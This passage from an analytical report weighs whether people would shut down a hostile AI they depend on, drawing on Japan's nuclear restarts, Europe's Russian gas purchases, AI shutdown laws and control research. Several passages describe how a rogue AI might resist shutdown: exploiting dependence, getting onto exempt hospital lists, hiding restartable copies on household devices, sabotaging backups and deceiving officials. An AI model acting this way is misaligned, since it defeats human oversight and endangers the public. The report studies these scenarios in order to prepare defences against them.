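### How dependence returned

The Liberal Democratic Party wanted to restart the reactors when it returned to power in December 2012, but by the end of 2021 it had restarted only ten. Public opinion moved faster after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and European buyers replacing Russian gas competed with Japan for shipments. In March that year an earthquake knocked out power stations during a cold spell, and the government warned that Tokyo might run short of electricity. In August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for more restarts and for work on new reactors. A poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun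 in February 2023, almost twelve years after the accident, was its first since then to find a majority in favor of restarts.

AI then added to the pressure to use nuclear power. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a survey by the website Nippon.com, reports that the energy plan of February 2025 called for the fullest possible use of existing reactors, when Japan expected data centers for generative AI to increase electricity demand. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 after 13 years and 10 months offline, bringing the number of restarted reactors to 15. In July the government announced a policy of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s.

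Reactors that stop for inspection no longer stay closed indefinitely. Genkai 3, on the southern island of Kyushu, stopped for inspection on 30 June 2026 and restarted on 27 October, according to Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*. The regulator has also become more flexible. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to stop a reactor because the company had missed the deadline for building a backup control center for use in a terrorist attack. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulation Authority extended that deadline for the industry in August 2026, so reactors did not have to stop.

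But the recovery is far from complete. Japanese reactors generated 101 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026). That is about a third of their output in 2010. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for Hamaoka, the plant Kan had asked it to close. In September its president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application to restart two of the plant's reactors. In November TEPCO postponed operation of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 by more than a year because construction of its anti-terrorism facility was delayed, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

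Niigata was still waiting for some of what it requested when it agreed to the restart. According to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026), the national government had started work on 24 of about 50 planned shelters and had not finished improving evacuation roads at any of 88 sites.

### Electricity that others could sell

Japan could make up the shortage with imported gas because the rest of the world was undamaged. It had the money to buy the gas, which tankers brought from Qatar, Australia and Malaysia. Most of Japan was undamaged too. More than 95 percent of the dead and missing were in three of the country's 47 prefectures, according to He and Tanaka. Survivors of a global catastrophe would have no such suppliers, and their closest equivalent to Japan's idle gas plants would be a spare data center that the AI had not reached.

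Electricity from one source is also unusually easy to replace with electricity from another. A hospital in Osaka runs the same on power from uranium or gas. Separability was therefore high, since Japan could give up its reactors and keep nearly everything that ran on them. An AI that designed each patient's treatment would be harder to separate from the care that relied on it, because buying more fuel would not replace it.

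Leaders could describe every closure as temporary because the reactors were shut down rather than destroyed. Kan might have found it much harder to ask Chubu Electric to destroy the Hamaoka plant than to close it. Even so, companies have decided to scrap 21 of the 54 reactors, including the ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, and 18 of the remaining 33 have never restarted. Engineers retired in the meantime, and some younger staff had never worked at a running reactor. Survivors who switched off an AI for a few months might likewise find that they had learned to live without it, or that nobody remembered how to run it.

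An AI would be better placed to exploit people's dependence than a reactor, which has no goals. It might threaten some regions, offer others cheap medicine, and use any delay to make itself harder to switch off. But people in Japan gave up their reactors for fear of an accident that might never happen, while survivors of an AI attack would be afraid of something that had already killed a large part of humanity on purpose.

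## Europe's purchases of Russian gas after 2022

European governments punished Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but they kept buying its gas. In November 2026, tankers from the Russian Arctic were still unloading it in EU ports. This is probably the closest real example of governments sparing an attacker because they needed what it supplied.

### Sanctions written around energy

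In 2021 the EU bought 150 billion cubic meters of gas from Russia, or 45 percent of its gas imports, according to the European Commission's *EU to fully end its dependency on Russian energy*. Germany got about 55 percent of its gas and 30 percent of all its energy from Russia, as Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The Power of Substitution*. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminals where ships could unload liquefied natural gas (LNG).

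The first sanctions were severe but let energy payments continue. Within a week of the invasion, EU governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in Europe and agreed to cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, banks' messaging network for international payments. They left Sberbank and Gazprombank connected because European companies paid for energy through them. Sberbank lost its access in June 2022, but in late 2023 Moll and colleagues were still complaining that Gazprombank had escaped sanctions.

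The EU then gave up Russian fuels roughly in order of how easily it could replace them. It banned coal from August 2022 and most seaborne crude oil from December, but not gas. Its first measure against Russian gas exports came in June 2024, according to *New EU sanctions* by the campaign coalition B4Ukraine. The measure only stopped Russia from using EU ports to transfer LNG to ships bound for other continents, and B4Ukraine says Germany had delayed it. The EU did not agree to ban imports of Russian LNG until October 2025.

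This is strong evidence that dependence delayed retaliation, because the same governments responded to the same invasion by moving much faster against the fuels they could do without. But dependence protected Russia's gas trade more than it protected Russia itself, since the EU armed Ukraine and froze Russia's reserves while the gas was still flowing. Moll and colleagues think fear of losing the gas also made Germany slower to send advanced weapons, though they leave it to historians to say how much slower.

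German leaders gave economic reasons for refusing an immediate embargo. Foreign minister Annalena Baerbock said that without Russian energy "it would be lights out" in Germany, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz feared for an "unbelievable number of jobs". Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?"

### The dispute over the cost

In March 2022, nine economists estimated in *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) that a sudden stop in Russian energy imports would reduce German output by between 0.5 and 3 percent. The pandemic had reduced output by 4.5 percent in 2020. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such calculations "irresponsible" on television.

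The two sides disagreed mainly about how easily firms could replace gas. Suppose gas accounts for 1 percent of an economy's spending and a fifth of the gas supply disappears. If every firm needs a fixed amount of gas for each thing it makes, a fifth of the workers and machines have nothing to do, and output falls by 20 percent. If firms have some flexibility, the price of gas rises and the firms that can most easily do without it stop buying it. One German glassmaker switched a furnace from gas to oil, which left more gas for factories that could not switch.

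Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is 0.05, firms use about 0.05 percent less gas relative to their other inputs when its relative price rises by 1 percent. Moll and colleagues use a standard formula for output:

Y = (α^(1/σ) × G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, G is gas, X is everything else that firms use, and α is the share of gas in spending. With α at 1 percent and X unchanged, the formula gives these losses of output:

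| Fall in gas supply | No substitution (σ = 0) | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% | 7% |

In the top row, very slight flexibility cuts the loss from 20 percent to 2.7, but it helps much less when more gas disappears. The worst case in *What if?* was a 30 percent fall with σ at 0.1, which costs 2.3 percent of national spending. The economists rounded this up to 3 percent to allow for effects they had left out, such as consumers cutting back. They had chosen a lower σ than most studies find. Even so, halving it would have raised the loss to 11 percent, so someone could in good faith have been much more pessimistic.

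The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, predicted that a halt to Russian gas imports would reduce German GDP by about 5 percent. The economist Tom Krebs, in a study funded by the trade union federation, put the loss as high as 12 percent, and a study for a business association put it as high as 12.7 percent. Moll and colleagues argue that the studies financed by interest groups made every estimate look unreliable, including those of independent economists. In May 2022 Jörg Kukies, Scholz's economic adviser, said that nobody would ever find out whether the cost was 2 percent or 10, and that the government was therefore taking a "pragmatic middle course". Uncertainty instead made players in RAND's exercises want to act more aggressively, but they were unsure how bad the next attack would be, not, like Kukies, what retaliation would cost.

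Ministers mainly took advice from the companies that had chosen to rely on Russian gas. These companies knew their factories best and were often right that a particular plant could not run on less gas. But a country can import what that plant makes. BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main German site and imported ammonia from its plants abroad. Survivors would face a similar problem in estimating K, the deaths from losing the AI's services. The engineers who ran those services would know most about them, but might take longer than others to accept that a hospital could manage without them.

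### What happened when Russia cut the supply

Russia ended the debate over a European embargo by cutting gas deliveries itself. It had withheld some deliveries since the summer of 2021. In the spring of 2022 it cut off Poland and Bulgaria for refusing to pay in rubles. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of normal, and at the end of August it shut the pipeline completely. Underwater explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later.

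Between July 2022 and March 2023, German industry used 26 percent less gas and households used 17 percent less than their averages for 2019 to 2021. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by almost a fifth, but the rest of industry hardly suffered. The economy grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter.

A fairer test compares output with what it would have been if the gas had kept coming. In the journal version of *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024) use a forecast from spring 2022 as a stand-in. Output over the year from July 2022 was 1.9 percent below the forecast, and the gap later grew to 3 percent. Both figures fit their original estimate. But gas was already expensive when the forecast was made, so the forecast may already include some of the damage.

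Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, remains more pessimistic. He finds that the whole energy crisis reduced output about as much as the pandemic or the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 did, and reduced real wages by far more. He also thinks Germany avoided a much worse outcome. Both Krebs and the economists who defend the low estimate are judging their own predictions.

There is still strong evidence that some people overstated the cost. The head of one industry-financed institute had warned that unemployment would rise by 2.5 to 3 million, but by the end of 2023 it had risen by about 350,000. An embargo in April 2022 might have been harder to bear than the later cutoff, because Germany used the months before the cutoff to store gas. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August 2022 and still had about 160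 in storage when winter ended. Without those imports it would have had 60 left, a quarter of its storage capacity. The calculation assumes that other countries would have sold Germany just as much gas if all of Europe had started bidding for it five months earlier.

Luck explains little of the result. The weather in 2022 was only slightly milder than expected, and Europe also faced broken French reactors, a drought that reduced hydroelectric power, and a fire that closed a large American LNG plant. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the economists were right but stresses that good policy was essential. Germany based its aid on past gas use. For example, a household that used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and now paid 25 cents for each would receive €1,040 however much it used that winter, so it would still save 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour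 it cut.

Extra gas from other countries mattered even more. Russia had supplied gas equal to about 41 percent of what Germany normally used in those months. Norway, the United States and other suppliers replaced most of it, so Germans had to cut their use by only 20 percent. Without those extra imports, Germany would have been near the bottom row of the table, where even σ = 0.1 gives a loss of 7 percent. Survivors of an AI attack might have no outside supplier to replace the AI systems they gave up.

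Europe also obtained some of its LNG by outbidding poorer countries. Pakistan, for example, struggled to buy LNG in 2022 and had long power cuts. German output figures don't include these losses, and they would be a poor guide to K even if they did, because a patient whose treatment stops may die, while a chemical plant can close for a winter and reopen in the spring.

### How imports fell, and partly recovered

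The EU's imports of Russian gas fell by about three-quarters in four years, but not steadily:

| Year | Russian gas imported (billion cubic meters) | Share of EU gas imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 150 | 45% |
| 2022 | About 80 | About 24% |
| 2023 | About 43 | About 15% |
| 2024 | 52 | 19% |
| 2025 | About 35 | About 13% |

Russia caused most of the steep fall in imports in 2022 and 2023. Imports rose again in 2024, as the European Commission's *Roadmap to fully end EU dependency on Russian energy* (2025) acknowledges, then fell in 2025 after Ukraine stopped carrying Russian gas to its western neighbors. Europeans coped with these losses by saving gas and buying it elsewhere. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025), Norway became the EU's largest supplier, and the EU's LNG market doubled between 2021 and 2024, with the United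 States selling the most.

Substitution did erode Russia's protection, and the evidence for this is strong for pipeline gas. However, it does not show that Europe would have replaced Russian gas so quickly by choice. Russia had more leverage while it was only threatening to cut off the gas. Once it did so, Europeans had to find substitutes and then had less to lose by retaliating. An AI that carried out a threat to withhold its services might lose leverage in the same way.

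The EU still paid about €7.2 billion for Russian LNG in 2025, according to High North News, most of it for gas from Yamal LNG, a plant in the Russian Arctic. Belgium more than doubled its imports from Yamal that year. After the EU banned the transfer of Russian LNG to ships bound elsewhere, Belgium kept the gas. Including pipeline gas, the EU's purchases of Russian gas were worth over €15 billion a year, according to Shipping Telegraph's *EU agrees on plan to end Russian gas imports by end 2027*.

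In 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which disrupted shipments of the Gulf LNG that Europe had been using as a substitute for Russian gas. RazomUA's *EU Paid Russia €2.88 Billion for Yamal Gas* reports that in the first quarter Europe imported 17 percent more from Yamal than a year earlier. By early December the EU's bill for Russian Arctic gas had reached €10.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026). EU ports expected 17 cargoes from Yamal in November, up from 10 in October. Survivors might likewise return to a hostile AI if a second disaster destroyed its replacement.

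Russia depends on this trade too. Yamal uses a small fleet of icebreaking tankers that can quickly unload in Belgium or France and return for more. Kirk (2026), in *The EU's Russian Gas Ban Is Coming*, an opinion piece against further exemptions, points out that Yamal stands to lose this short route just when winter ice makes the voyage to Asia hardest. From January to October 2026, the EU took four of every five tons Yamal shipped. European governments could therefore have hurt Russia by refusing the gas, but they hesitated to do so.

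### A ban with delays and exemptions

The EU now has a law to end the trade. Jones Day's *EU Moves to End Russian Natural Gas Imports and Prepare Oil Ban* (2026) reports that the EU adopted it on 26 January 2026 and that it came into force on 3 February, almost four years after the invasion. The dates depend on the type of contract, as a summary by the European Parliament explains:

| Type of contract | Ban applies from |
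|---|---|
| New contracts | 18 March 2026 |
| Short-term LNG contracts signed before 17 June 2025 | 25 April 2026 |
| Short-term pipeline contracts signed before 17 June 2025 | 17 June 2026 |
| Long-term LNG contracts | 1 January 2027 |
| Long-term pipeline contracts | Autumn 2027 |

The ban's early dates had little effect. According to The Kyiv Independent's *'Disappointing' — Russian Arctic LNG imports to EU rise despite ban*, contracts signed between 17 June 2025 and 18 March 2026 remained valid, which analysts called a significant loophole. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe still can't kick its Russian gas habit* reports that 23 of the 25 cargoes that left Yamal in May 2026 went to the EU. The law also lets the Commission briefly suspend parts of the ban in a supply emergency. Kirk notes that governments have since agreed to let some shipments to buyers outside the EU continue under prewar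 contracts.

The countries that still needed Russian energy resisted longest. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the law and Bulgaria abstained, according to High North News. They could not block it because the EU had written it as trade law, which needs only a qualified majority. A sanction needs every government's consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New EU sanctions package includes first ever ban on Russian LNG imports*. Hungary and Slovakia objected to the use of trade law, and Slovakia has sued to overturn the ban. Survivors of an AI attack might have no similar way to outvote a country that wanted to keep its AI.

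European governments have nevertheless become more determined to stop buying Russian gas as they have come to need less of it. In October 2026 the Commission ruled out a return to Russian gas even after a peace agreement, according to Vedomosti's *Еврокомиссия исключила импорт российского газа даже после мира на Украине* (2026). Hardly any European leader would have promised that in March 2022. But the main test will come in January 2027, when the ban extends to long-term LNG contracts.

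### A war in someone else's country

Europe's hesitation to embargo Russian energy is limited evidence of how survivors of an AI attack would act, because Russia was not attacking the EU. Most of the people dying were Ukrainians, and an embargo would have meant lost jobs and less heating in Germany. A government that expected to lose its own population would have a much stronger reason to accept such hardship. It was also unclear how much an embargo would weaken Russia, which could sell its oil elsewhere and print rubles to pay its soldiers.

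Ukraine let Russian gas cross its territory until the transit contract expired on 1 January 2025, even though it was fighting for survival. It had stopped buying gas directly from Russia in 2015, but it earned transit fees, and some of its western neighbors still needed the gas. Closing the pipeline would have cost Russia money without stopping its army, and it might have angered governments whose help Ukraine needed. Ukraine showed this restraint over the pipeline while attacking Russian oil refineries with drones. Survivors who believed that one data center was planning the next attack would have far more to gain by striking it than Ukraine had by closing the pipeline.

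Germany's need for Nord Stream did not protect the pipeline from others. German investigators blamed a group of Ukrainians for the explosions, while the Ukrainian government has denied involvement. If the investigators are right, people who did not need the gas destroyed a pipeline that Germany had been afraid to give up. Russia had already stopped the flow, so the explosions did not interrupt any supply, but Germany could no longer count on the flow resuming.

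Delay also helped Russia, which earned record export revenues in 2022, when Europe was still paying very high prices for Russian oil and gas. Europe took four years to reduce its dependence enough to pass a ban, but Russia could not use that time to copy itself, unlike the AI in the earlier model.

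## Rules and fallback plans for shutting down AI in use

Europe found most of its substitutes for Russian gas after Russia had begun cutting the supply. Survivors of an AI attack might not have that time, so they would need substitutes for their AI systems before the attack. Legislators and researchers have proposed such preparations, mostly for smaller emergencies. They have written much more about how to switch an AI off than about how to keep patients alive afterwards.

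### A duty to shut down, and a reason to hesitate

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would at first have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every copy or modified version the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown.

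The bill's next sentence qualified this by requiring the developer, during a shutdown, to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health.

*SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the committee wanted the bill to provide effective oversight in case people lost control of autonomous AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee also reassured programmers that developers would have to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so a model that anyone could download would not contain a kill switch. Its summary of the June version includes the shutdown duty but does not mention infrastructure. The version the legislature passed in August covers both.

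The infrastructure clause is sensible, but it would have given developers the same dilemma as the survivors. A developer whose model dispatched ambulances would have had a legal reason to hesitate before shutting it down, unlike the developer of a model for video games. The words "as appropriate" leave open whether the developer should delay the shutdown, warn hospitals first or keep some versions running. The bill refers to "particular covered model derivatives", so a developer could perhaps have stopped a public chatbot at once and a hospital's version a day later. But if the danger came from the underlying model, the hospital's version would probably share it.

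The bill required developers to consider K, the earlier model's term for the number of people who would die because services stopped, but nobody had to reduce it. Hospitals that used an AI model did not have to keep a substitute. The bill also required cloud companies to be able to shut down large AI models that their customers were running, and that requirement did not mention infrastructure. A cloud company could therefore have acted while a developer hesitated, though it would probably have known less about who depended on the AI model.

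Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as Druzin and colleagues note. He objected mainly because it singled out models by size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

### What the law requires in 2026

No American state law in force in 2026 appears to contain a comparable duty. California replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) describes both laws as "disclosure-driven". Both require developers to report serious incidents, which warns officials but doesn't give a hospital another way to work. The deadline is 15 days in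 California, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die, and 72 hours in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Montana came closest to requiring a fallback. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required any organization that used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to return control to people "within a reasonable amount of time". The organization also had to maintain and test a plan for running the facility without the AI. The bill included a warning about disruption, worded much like California's, and these requirements were meant to reduce that disruption.

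Legislators then removed the shutdown requirement, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports. The final text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), no longer explicitly requires a fallback plan. It requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the organization may write after it starts using the AI.

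The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supply. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make such systems robust but does not require them. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until at least December 2027.

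| Rule | Ability to shut down | Attention to disruption | Fallback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Required | Required | Not required | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Montana bill as introduced | Required for infrastructure | Required | Required, with tests | Weakened before passage |
| Montana law | Not required | Not explicitly required | Not explicitly required | In force |
| SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Not required | In force |
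| RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Not required | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Must stop safely | Suggested | High-risk rules delayed |

Some older kinds of regulation require more. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have tested plans for leaving the outside computing services that run their critical functions, whether or not those services use AI. But a bank's plan may be to move to another cloud company, which would not help if the same AI had infiltrated both.

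### Who keeps access when a company pulls its model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) takes the methods that cybersecurity teams use after a break-in and adapts them for AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. A company can ban some users, limit the number of requests, disable abilities such as web browsing, forbid risky uses or shut the model down. The milder steps do less harm to customers, so a company should find them easier to take early.

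O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once many other products use it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had time to depend on them. A company that withdraws a popular model may lose its customers to a less careful rival.

They propose that companies agree on substitutes with safety-critical customers in advance. A customer might switch to an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and its contract would require such a plan. They concede that some customers would not keep adequate backups. They also think that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

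They would also let a few essential customers, such as emergency services, keep using a model after everyone else had lost access. Two of their invented scenarios show how this could go wrong. In one, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, but about 15 percent of the essential customers' requests still get unrelated answers until staff shut the model down completely. In the other, the company ends all access because attackers could break into the exempt accounts. To keep running, a rogue AI would try to get its customers onto the exempt list, most obviously by serving hospitals.

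Earlier models may be unsafe too. In the scenario about stolen computing power, the company will not go back to its older models until it has checked them for the same behavior. A hospital whose only fallback was last year's model would have nothing to use during those checks.

The framework applies only to models that a developer or its partner still controls, and it assumes that the company's staff are at work and can reach their customers. O'Brien and colleagues leave the question of which customers a shutdown would hurt most to later research. Survivors would need a list of those customers in the first hours after an attack, and the people who could draw it up might be dead.

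### Plans for an AI that has escaped

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what governments would need if an AI were already out of control. They want governments to have ways to find the computers it is using and to stop it from renting more. They also suggest studying whether governments could, as a last resort, shut down parts of the power grid or use electromagnetic pulse weapons. They think it would be relatively simple to shut down an AI confined to data centers, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

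They say little about fallback plans. They recommend fail-safes to stop failures from cascading through stock markets, power grids and supply chains, but do not discuss how a hospital would work while the grid was off. One of their plans is for a world in which leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm, which is close to the survivors' position. Under that plan, governments might still allow some AI work after checking it, so they could halt dangerous AI without ending every useful service.

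In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework that gives fallback plans a much larger role. He sorts responses to a hostile AI into three classes. The mildest affects at most a single data center. The next shuts down groups of data centers and parts of the network. The most drastic shuts down power and production, and he expects the resulting loss of food, water and medical supplies to affect billions of people.

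Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know their country can survive it. Storing food would therefore reduce the danger from AI without changing the AI itself. It might also deter an attack, because the AI could not count on survivors to spare it. The earlier model supports his reasoning. In its example, a weak strike saves 120 million expected lives but kills 200 million people by stopping services. Backups would make the strike worthwhile if they saved more than 40 percent of those people.

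The backups might have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments begin to relax their restrictions. People would have to search or replace the hardware before they could safely reconnect everything, so a hospital that can manage on paper for a month might need to do so for a year.

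His rule for choosing a response is less convincing. He suggests that a drastic measure becomes justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the measure would do. But the choice should depend on the harm still to come, as in the earlier model, because an AI that had killed nobody might be about to kill billions. He also wants very high confidence that the threat is real before anyone shuts down the power, though he admits that such confidence may not come quickly.

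Gruetzemacher acknowledges leaving out how to detect a rogue AI and how countries would coordinate. He names food, medicine and electricity as priorities but leaves a fuller discussion of medical supplies and energy to later work. He does not plan for replacing the AI services themselves. A country with a year's grain in storage could still lose patients whose treatments an AI had designed. Players in RAND's exercises also asked for backup systems, but none of these three papers contains a design for one.

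### Building AI data centers away from cities

Governments could also lower K by keeping the most dangerous AI apart from the services people need. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang recommend building AI data centers far from population centers. This is part of a plan they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Barnett and colleagues summarize it, states would threaten to sabotage one another's projects to prevent anyone from developing destabilizing AI. Because the sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centers, building them in remote places would keep civilian deaths down.

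Placing data centers at remote sites would protect people from the explosion if one were attacked, but not from losing the services it runs. A hospital in Chicago can depend on a data center in North Dakota. For survivors to shut down the most capable AI without cutting off hospitals, it would need to be in buildings that run no hospital systems and have their own power supply and network connections. Operators are partly doing the opposite by converting ordinary data centers to hold a mix of chips.

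Barnett and colleagues suggest gathering AI chips into a small number of declared data centers, which would make a rogue AI easier to find. In the earlier model, this raises s, the share of the danger that a strike removes, but it also raises K if hospitals' AI models are in the same few buildings. Governments could reduce this problem by keeping the newest and most capable systems at separate sites from the models that hospitals use. That would work only if a rogue AI could not copy itself between the two groups of sites.

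A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to put its AI next to a hospital, where an enemy would be more reluctant to bomb it. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions discourages this by requiring its members to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military targets in or near densely populated areas. But the United States has not ratified the protocol, and a commercial data center may not count as a military target until the army uses it.

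Critics doubt that the sabotage would work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that rivals might not notice a dangerous project in time, because they would be watching chips and buildings when the decisive advance could be a better algorithm. A few strikes might also fail to stop an AI that had already escaped. Gruetzemacher thought in 2026 that if shutting down one data center is not enough, shutting down two or three is unlikely to be enough either. States that fear sabotage may also scatter their AI, as the UAE plans to do after the Gulf strikes.

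Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop a dangerous AI before it is finished, while its developers may still have it in one place. Survivors would face a finished AI that might have copies in many countries. Remote sites would help them only if governments had already built the sites and the AI had stayed there.

### Iran's domestic network

Iran has separated its essential computing from the outside world nationwide, though for political reasons. Its National Information Network lets computers inside the country communicate when the links to the global Internet are off. International traffic passes through a few state-controlled gateways, which officials can close without stopping domestic traffic. The government also pressed banks, ministries and companies to use Iranian data centers and made domestic traffic cheaper for customers.

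In November 2019 a sudden rise in gasoline prices set off protests in Iran, and the government cut almost all international internet connections for about a week. Engineers took roughly a day to complete the shutdown. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 5 percent of normal. Many banking and government services kept working, although some Iranian websites had trouble because they relied on foreign software. Estimates of the economic cost range from several hundred million dollars to about $1.5 billion.

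Iran's government again cut most international internet connections during the June 2025 war with Israel, saying this would stop cyberattacks. Survivors might attempt something similar against an AI operating from abroad.

On 8 January 2026, during another wave of protests, Iran's government went further and temporarily disrupted telephone calls and the domestic network as well. The communications minister put the cost at about $36 million a day, or roughly 40 cents per person, and online sales reportedly fell by 80 percent. The government restricted the Internet again after the United States and Israel attacked in February.

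Iran's experience supports Gruetzemacher's claim that a fallback makes a shutdown easier to order. In 2019 its leaders could cut off the global internet without stopping every bank card. But in January 2026 they were willing to lose domestic services too, so fear of being overthrown may explain the shutdowns better than the fallback does. Shopkeepers and families, who had no say in the decision, also bore much of the harm.

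A similar network would help survivors only if the AI were outside it. If a copy were already running in a data center in Tehran, the domestic network would keep it connected to Iran's banks and ministries while cutting Iranian engineers off from foreign help.

### Cost, lost skills and misuse

Backups cost money every year and may never be needed. A hospital that pays nurses to practice working on paper has less to spend on patients, and a company that keeps spare computers idle will charge more than its rivals. But a country does not have to duplicate everything. South Korea put only 40 of the 709 government systems affected by the Daejeon fire in its top grade, and Finland has kept emergency stocks of grain, fuel and medicine for decades. A law that applied to every hospital would also keep the careful ones from being at a disadvantage, although Montana's legislators would not impose even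 a milder duty on infrastructure operators.

People also lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a potentially precancerous growth 28 percent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22 percent of the time afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, but a decline within months is worrying for anyone relying on doctors to take over after years of using AI.

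Regular practice can preserve some skills, and institutions can recover others while someone still remembers them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and began again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Practice does not help with work that people have never been able to do, such as designing a separate treatment for each of a billion patients.

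A capable AI would try to compromise the backups before it attacked. Suppose backups could save 100 million of the 200 million people who would otherwise die in the weak strike described above. The strike would then kill 100 million people and save 120 million. But if the chance that the AI had disabled all the backups were more than one in five, expected deaths would exceed 120 million and survivors would do better to hold back. Paper records, hand pumps and old software on computers that have never been online are harder to compromise than a second AI model, though they do less. Testing backups without warning would reveal some sabotage, but not a fault designed to appear only after an attack.

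The most serious objection is that governments would use these powers against their own people. While Iran was largely cut off from the internet in November 2019, its security forces killed more than 300 people, according to Amnesty International, and most Iranians could not send videos of the killings abroad. In January 2026 the security forces killed thousands. A government with a tested plan for isolating data centers could use it to silence newspapers and opposition parties, and could claim that a rogue AI had left it no choice.

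Some safeguards would limit a government's abuse of shutdown powers. Engineers could build switches that stop AI models without cutting off telephones or news sites, and a law could make every shutdown order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it. But the design that best stops a rogue AI may protect citizens poorly from an abusive government. Gruetzemacher wants automatic shutdown systems to disconnect if they fail, and would require two people to authorize restarting the power after a shutdown. This would make it hard for an AI to turn itself back on, but equally hard for citizens to reverse a wrongful shutdown order. Requiring several people to approve the shutdown itself would protect citizens better, but it would also give the AI more time to act and more officials to deceive.

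Good backups could also make a rich country too willing to bomb data centers that a poorer neighbor's hospitals still need. The rich country could reduce that danger by paying for the neighbor's backups too, which would give the neighbor less reason to protect the AI.
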